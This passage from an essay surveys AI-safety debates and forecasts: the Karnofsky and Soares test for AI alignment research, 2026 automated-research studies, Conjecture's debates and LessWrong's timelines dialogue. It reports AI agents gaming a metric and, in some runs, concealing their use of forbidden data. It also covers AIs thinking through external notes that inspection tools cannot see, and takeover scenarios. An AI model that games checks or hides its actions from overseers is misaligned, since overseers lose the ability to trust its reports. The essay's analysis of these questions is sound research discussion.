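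Karnofsky could imagine reaching about 70% confidence in Soares's view if he thought it through in more detail, but he didn't trust Soares to have thought about it as well as Soares believed. He came away finding the argument much more reasonable than the mathematical arguments about coherent preferences that he had previously associated with this position, but he wasn't sure that his overall estimate of the danger had changed.

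### What should change their minds

Karnofsky proposed that Soares should move toward Karnofsky's view if humanity was still here and AIs trained roughly as in early 2023, mostly by text prediction with some reinforcement learning on top, were doing really useful alignment research. At least some of these AIs would also have to still seem silly in important ways or show little sign of reflecting on their goals.

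To define "really useful" more precisely, he listed about a dozen papers and essays, including a study of how a small language model works out which name belongs in a sentence, and a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows when humans can't check the answer. An AI, or an easily identified group of AIs, would have to be the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the 20th percentile of that list. The paper would also have to show that the AI could "truly wrestle with the alignment problem" and hadn't just found a weird trick. Karnofsky wasn't claiming that many such papers would be enough to save anyone.

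Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if such work was noticeably missing while AI was thriving elsewhere, meaning that AIs were fairly often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*. He had no comparable test for restraint, because Soares expected restraint to fail only in situations unlike any that people could safely observe.

Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, since he considered much past alignment work obviously hopeless. Karnofsky saw the same problem. If he found an AI's papers impressive and Soares didn't, each might think events had supported his view.

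### The test in late 2026

AIs now do a good deal of alignment research, mostly on problems where a computer can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, as a stand-in for humans supervising AIs smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

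The newsletter Import AI (2026) said that setting research directions was the only meaningful role left to a human in this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) suggests that even this role may matter less on some problems. In the study, Claude agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. Starting the agents from a human's idea didn't improve their results. The comparison was uneven, because the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the 28 researchers couldn't revise theirs.

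The agents devised the winning methods in both studies, so they have a good claim to be the top contributors. It's less clear that they wrestled with the alignment problem in Karnofsky's sense. Humans chose the problems and decided how to measure success. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a production model, they found no clear improvement. Chen and colleagues deliberately set aside problems that are hard to supervise. They give eliciting latent knowledge as an example, which is the subject of a report on Karnofsky's list.

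Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of understanding what to aim for and how to measure it. He thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for today's AI. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied how AI agents create benchmarks, likewise found that humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes progress on theory as well. Agents at the startup Resolution wrote about 600,000 lines of computer-checkable mathematics in about a week, as groundwork for studying how models generalize. But they worked from a 112-page plan that a human researcher had developed with AI help and that closely followed existing literature, while Soares's argument was about what happens when there is no such plan.

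Karnofsky's other conditions are also open to dispute. Humanity is still here, but reinforcement learning makes up much more of training than it did in early 2023, and both men thought that rewarding AIs for ambitious results was dangerous. The agents also cheat. Those in Wen and colleagues' study scored well without solving the intended problem by exploiting the fact that the most common answer to a math problem was often correct. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to conceal the use of forbidden data. This looks like a mild case of learning to avoid getting caught, though it is far from seeking power.

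So AI has come close to passing Karnofsky's test in experimental research, but hasn't clearly passed it in the conceptual research where Soares expected the danger. AI systems now also solve open problems in mathematics, and if conceptual alignment research keeps lagging behind, Karnofsky should, by his own test, move toward Soares's view.

People who want AI to do alignment research still refer to the exchange. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* links to it, and his work that year partly inspired the research plan that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could go wrong even if the AIs have no hidden goals. Human reviewers are poor judges of some questions, such as how much a laboratory result reveals about a more powerful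 AI. Training AIs to win the reviewers' approval would leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. The AIs would also share training and therefore blind spots, so 100 of their studies might be worth far fewer independent ones. If this is right, Karnofsky's narrow, unreflective researcher could be harmless itself and still persuade people to deploy something dangerous. His test has a similar weakness, since somebody has to judge whether an alignment paper is impressive.

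Christiano, whom Karnofsky had cited in support of his own position, now thinks a great deal depends on the outcome. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting humans control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will work out the solution as they rapidly become more capable.

### Conjecture's discussions

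While Karnofsky and Soares were writing on Slack, the AI safety company Conjecture was also using it for a series of shorter debates. Miotti (2023), in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, says that the success of the MIRI conversations prompted the project, which was meant to identify cruxes and publish the debates whenever possible. Participants agreed on topics beforehand and typed live for about two hours, with a moderator when one was available. Conjecture published a summary followed by the transcript.

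Christiano debated Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture on December 11, 2022. The main crux in *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* is whether aligning individual AI systems would be enough. Alfour feared that they would become parts of a larger system that nobody had aligned. For example, an AI that takes notes on the internet might do some of its thinking through those notes, where tools for inspecting the model wouldn't find it. Christiano agreed in principle that an AI with even a pencil and paper can think in ways that the AI alone cannot. He also accepted that such a combination could disempower everyone without the AI internally representing that fact. But he asked how this differed from humans relying more and more on computers, and why an AI trained to judge plans, including their effects on alignment, would fail to foresee the problem. AI agents now routinely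 work through notes. Each of Chen and colleagues' agents, for instance, starts every round afresh and relies on a memory file to know what it has already tried.

In the transcript, a disagreement about numbers also distracts from the crux, which is what counts as alignment work. Christiano expected 5–50% of AI investment to go to alignment, and Alfour expected 1–5%. Christiano guessed that Alfour wouldn't consider most of that spending real alignment work, and Alfour agreed that this was his point, so measuring the spending would have settled little.

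Rohin Shah, who had also taken the less pessimistic side in 2021, debated Conjecture's Connor Leahy the same month. Leahy put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similar at 90%, and Shah thought it less likely than not. In Jimenez (2023), *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, they disagreed about whether humans could keep checking an AI's decisions until it pursued goals about as coherently as a person does. Shah thought close supervision up to that point had a reasonable chance of giving the AI roughly the right motives. Leahy expected the AI's abilities to jump before then, making it too intelligent to manage.

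Shah thought an AI would need at least a year to go from incoherent to coherent enough to take over the world. Leahy expected it to take less, but added that even a year was short. Shah replied that people would have been developing better oversight tools for some time before that year began. Leahy thought this assumed the tools would arrive when needed, which was much of what he doubted. So forecasting how long the transition would take might have narrowed their disagreement without ending it.

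Conjecture's retrospective, published before the debate with Shah, was mixed. Participants and moderators had found the discussions enjoyable and valuable, and Conjecture expected even a few published ones to improve public debate. But the discussions took a lot of time to organize, and many people who wanted to take part said their employers wouldn't allow it. Participants could edit the transcript, remove sensitive passages or veto publication, but this didn't reassure the employers. One OpenAI researcher completed a discussion, but OpenAI strongly advised against publishing it, so Conjecture didn't. Conjecture concluded that it lacked the status to attract enough people, paused the project and encouraged someone better known to try.

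The retrospective made the resistance sound broader than it was. Shah replied that DeepMind hadn't discouraged him from speaking, and that Conjecture had yet to clean up his transcript. Miotti conceded in the comments that he had overgeneralized. The people he approached at Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI hadn't been interested at the time, while those at Anthropic had cited its strict rules on public communication.

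## LessWrong's Dialogues feature and the 2023 exchange on AI timelines

Within months of Conjecture's pause, the LessWrong team tried something similar, inspired by MIRI's 2021 conversations. On April 1, 2023, *New LW Feature “Debates”* (Ruby, 2023) announced a tool for holding debates on the site. Moving MIRI's exchanges from Discord into LessWrong's editor had taken a lot of work.

Some readers suspected that the debates were an April Fools' joke. In the first, two language models, GPT-4 and Claude+, argued about whether humans could supervise advanced AIs by having them debate each other. Ruby told Claude+ to defend the idea, but it conceded most of GPT-4's case within a few turns, and Ruby had to choose a new topic.

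The feature was first described with the word "debate", but that name didn't last. One reader objected that debates split people into camps and make them want to win, and thought ordinary comments would work better. Another commenter liked the feature but agreed that "debate" suggested a contest for the audience's approval, and soon came to prefer "dialogue".

*Announcing Dialogues* (October 2023) opened the renamed feature to everyone on the site, after about ten trials. A user starts a draft and invites one or more partners. They all type into the same document and see each other's words as they appear. They can start drafting a reply before a partner has finished, as long as they let the partner post first. Edits to a partner's words appear as suggestions for the partner to accept or reject. Participants were advised to publish after three or four substantial exchanges, if everyone agreed,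 and to continue in public if readers were interested. They could also cut passages before publishing, so the result might range from a raw log to a much tidier text.

In November 2023 the team added a page for finding dialogue partners. *New LessWrong feature* explains that users ticked the names of people they might like to talk to, and the site revealed a tick only if it was mutual. It then asked both people for topics. One user pointed out that the site's notifications and its list of recently active users together revealed more about who had ticked whom than the team seemed to intend. Another thought the secrecy was counterproductive because an anonymous notification was more annoying than a message. A third said they would never write to their top matches, who all knew much more than they did, for fear of distracting them from alignment research.

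The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, adopted the feature the same month for a week of debate about donations. The forum's team warned that they might remove the feature if few people used it.

### Three forecasts

The best-known dialogue made with the feature, *AI Timelines*, came out in November 2023. Habryka moderated while Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (of Epoch AI) typed to each other for three hours. Each of the three had spent at least hundreds of hours on forecasting AI. Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. The question was about what AI could do, so people might still hold many of those jobs at that point.

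Kokotajlo and Cotra started from the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need and when developers will have that much. It treats better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Their views had already moved closer before the dialogue. Cotra thought that in 2020 Kokotajlo had been more right than she was about AI coming from language models and a lot of tinkering. Kokotajlo admitted he had been wrong to assume that some company would always pursue the fastest route with enthusiasm. He felt that they now agreed qualitatively but disagreed quantitatively, and Cotra thought this was basically right.

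Much of their remaining disagreement was about what they called the compute overhang. In 2023, developers could still train much larger models simply by spending more money. Cotra expected the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, developers would need more chip factories and data centers, which would slow them down. She gave AI about a 25% chance of reaching the 99% mark before this slowdown, and Kokotajlo gave it about 50%. This twofold difference helps explain why their medians were nine years apart, since the wait is likely to be much longer if AI doesn't arrive during the fast period. Cotra found such a small difference in evidence hard to argue about, because either of them could have picked it up almost anywhere.

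Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about what would happen once AI could do an engineer's job. Kokotajlo thought AI engineers working at ten times human speed could make much of OpenAI's research go about ten times faster. Cotra thought a tenfold speed-up was a lot to expect and would come only after companies had reorganized their work around the new systems.

The participants also differed on how much delay to allow for. Kokotajlo suggested that the others would multiply a forecast to account for unexpected problems, whereas he would add about three years. He thought people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, people don't halve the slope of a graph of falling solar prices because projects usually run late. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, so a date of 2027 already doubled the wait.

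Erdil gave the computing model a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. He would roughly agree with Cotra if the model was right, but otherwise he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. His 40-year estimate combined these two very different forecasts, and he gave a one-in-five chance that AGI would take more than 175 years.

### The search for a shared crux

The most promising crux was transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something very different. Cotra's example was that humans evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah but can run companies with the same brains. Neither she nor Erdil expected AI to come close to humans at this in the next few years. This was one of Erdil's main reasons for expecting persistent weaknesses to stop AI from replacing people throughout the economy. Cotra thought developers could get around the problem by training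 AI directly on AI research. The AI would then have instincts for coding, as grizzly bears have instincts for catching salmon, without being good at everything else.

Cotra proposed testing whether an AI trained on other kinds of video games could become decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play. Erdil said seeing this in 2025 would probably bring him substantially closer to her view. Cotra would move toward Kokotajlo's timelines if she saw extreme transfer. Habryka writes in his introduction that better transfer would shorten all three forecasts, but according to the closing summary, which all three participants approved, transfer isn't a crux for Kokotajlo. It was a double crux for Cotra and Erdil, though not a very informative one, since both already expected that AI would not transfer skills this well for some years.

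Kokotajlo was less specific about what would change his mind. He said he would do so if other scenarios came to seem more plausible, which is true of almost anyone. He was more concrete in the comments, where he told a reader that he would admit he had been totally wrong about something if AI made no significant progress within four years on long-term memory and on work that proceeds by trial and error.

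The three may have spent too little time on their deepest disagreement. Erdil said at the start that he was skeptical of arguments for wild conclusions, such as energy use growing a thousandfold in 10 or 20 years. He could imagine compelling stories on both sides and didn't trust himself to choose between them. Kokotajlo considered this skepticism a poor guide compared with building and debating models, but wasn't sure how to make progress on the question. They moved on because it mattered less to their forecast about remote jobs. Yet Erdil said it affected that forecast too, and his doubts about the computing model seem to come from the same caution. Ngo and Yudkowsky had reached a similar impasse over how far to trust abstract ideas, as had the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

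### Kokotajlo's scenario

Near the end, Kokotajlo quickly wrote a scenario in six stages and asked how each stage would change everyone's probability of AGI by 2027.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: further training makes it a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
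| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are reportedly twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at the company that built it | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four stages would have widened the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil from 44 points to 60. Erdil would also have raised his estimate in response to the evidence, but he started much lower. Measured in odds, those stages would have multiplied his estimate by about 7, Kokotajlo's by 9 and Cotra's by 12.

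The estimates seemed to agree completely at stage 5, but Erdil's 95% surprised Cotra. He explained that he had imagined an AI doing all the work of running an AI lab, and that he might hardly move from his 30% if it could automate only the research. So even this apparent agreement depended on transfer, because it assumed that an AI able to do AI research could do nearly everything else.

### What happened to the forecasts

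In early 2025 a LessWrong reviewer judged that most of the considerations in the dialogue were still relevant, but that AI had progressed substantially faster than in the future Erdil considered typical. Erdil had imagined individual AI labs earning around $30 billion a year after ten years. OpenAI earned $4 billion in 2024, and the reviewer calculated that it would reach about $30 billion in 2026 if AI revenue kept tripling every year. Erdil had also suggested that AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but it did so in less than two.

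All three forecasters replied to the review. Erdil found the point about revenue particularly striking and reduced his median estimate from 40 years away to 30, which moved the date from about 2063 to 2055. He also acknowledged that progress in reasoning had sped up and that AI systems were more useful than he had expected. He didn't shorten his estimate further because AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long tasks was still improving at roughly the rate he had expected.

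Cotra's forecast had moved further relative to where it started. The reviewer's timeline was roughly the geometric mean of her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, which would be about seven years. Cotra said her view was now similar or slightly slower, so her median had probably moved from 2036 to the early 2030s. Around the time of the dialogue, she had started funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts up to a few hours. She had expected AI to master them in two or three years, but it was on course to do so in half that time. But she still had no AI assistant that could reliably book flights or do her shopping, which she had expected to see first. She wrote that if she had seen both the faster progress and such an assistant, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's.

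Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. The other two had moved toward him, which narrowed the gap between him and Erdil from 36 years to about 28. But Kokotajlo now expected to wait only two or three years, so Erdil's expected wait was still at least ten times as long.

Events, rather than the dialogue, seem to have changed Cotra's and Erdil's views. Cotra attributed her change mainly to AI agents' performance on benchmarks, and Erdil gave most weight to revenue. Neither credited an argument that Kokotajlo had made. The dialogue did leave a record of what each had expected, which made it easier to see who should be surprised, but the record was rough. The reviewer thought the 2024 part of Kokotajlo's scenario had been too aggressive, and Kokotajlo replied that he had meant it as a thought experiment and that his actual median was about a year later.

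In a later comment, Kokotajlo judged that the world had reached roughly stage 4, a few months behind the scenario. Stage 6 did not arrive on time, but his original four-year forecast runs until November 2027.

Over dinner, Kokotajlo and Erdil found what may be a better test. By Kokotajlo's account, they disagreed about when AI assistants could replace the engineers he would need to carry out his ideas for machine-learning experiments. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. If it happened within 4 years, Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's. This is a full double crux with a deadline. The Claude agents that ran alignment experiments in 2026 wrote and tested their own code, so Kokotajlo's prediction seems closer to right, at least for experiments that a computer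 can score.

Kokotajlo has also run improved versions of the scenario exercise several times, asking people to write the future they consider most typical. Participants found this valuable but got more from writing their own scenario than from discussing it, so later sessions have mostly dropped the discussion. The reviewer thought prototyping this exercise might have been the dialogue's most important effect, but was unsure how many people had changed their minds as a result.

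### Uptake and complaints

Few dialogues attracted this much attention, and many LessWrong users didn't know how to start one. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports that only about 20% of users knew how to use the feature, even though its button was right below the one for a new post. Of the 558 people who took the survey, 389 answered this question. Anyone who knew none of the listed features had nothing to tick, so the true share may have been lower. The figure also doesn't measure how many users had written a dialogue. The feature was only a few months old, and about 40% of respondents had never written a post of any kind.

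The button for starting a dialogue later became harder to find. By March 2024, users had to visit another person's profile to start one, and a later commenter found the option on a separate Dialogues page. Another commenter was sad that dialogues were being used less, and suggested offering one automatically when two people were already replying back and forth in the comments.

One reader considered dialogues generally low in quality and thought the good ones were closer to interviews, in which someone with something to say talks to a curious partner. The person who chose to feature the timelines dialogue on LessWrong was glad it began with Habryka's summary, because dialogues can be tricky to get through. Another reader called that dialogue a favorite and found the format useful for learning what particular people thought about unfamiliar subjects.

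A more specific complaint was that a dialogue is a single chain of messages. If one person makes four points, the other has to answer all of them at length or drop some. Readers of *Announcing Dialogues* asked for branches, so that participants could follow one point to the root of a disagreement and then return to the others. One pointed out that people would also want to rejoin branches, which would be hard to display. The single chain caused problems in the timelines dialogue, where Habryka put off Erdil's disagreements while he looked for cruxes between Cotra and Kokotajlo, and the group never returned to the question of whether governments would slow AI down.

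Writers disagreed about how much work a dialogue takes. One said that each of their dialogues had taken substantially less time than almost any of their posts. Another spent a long time working out what a partner must believe to say what they had said, and thought dialogues received too little recognition for the effort. That work may be unavoidable in a serious search for cruxes, but it is less necessary when a group wants only to record different views of the same events. In one early dialogue, several people looked back on a research project at MIRI, and one participant liked being able to present their perspectives side by side without having to combine them into a single account.

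Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil revisited their forecasts in 2025 in the ordinary comments below the original dialogue. The discussion ran to thousands of words and split into separate threads about benchmarks, personal assistants and Erdil's new median, so participants could reply without waiting for a turn.
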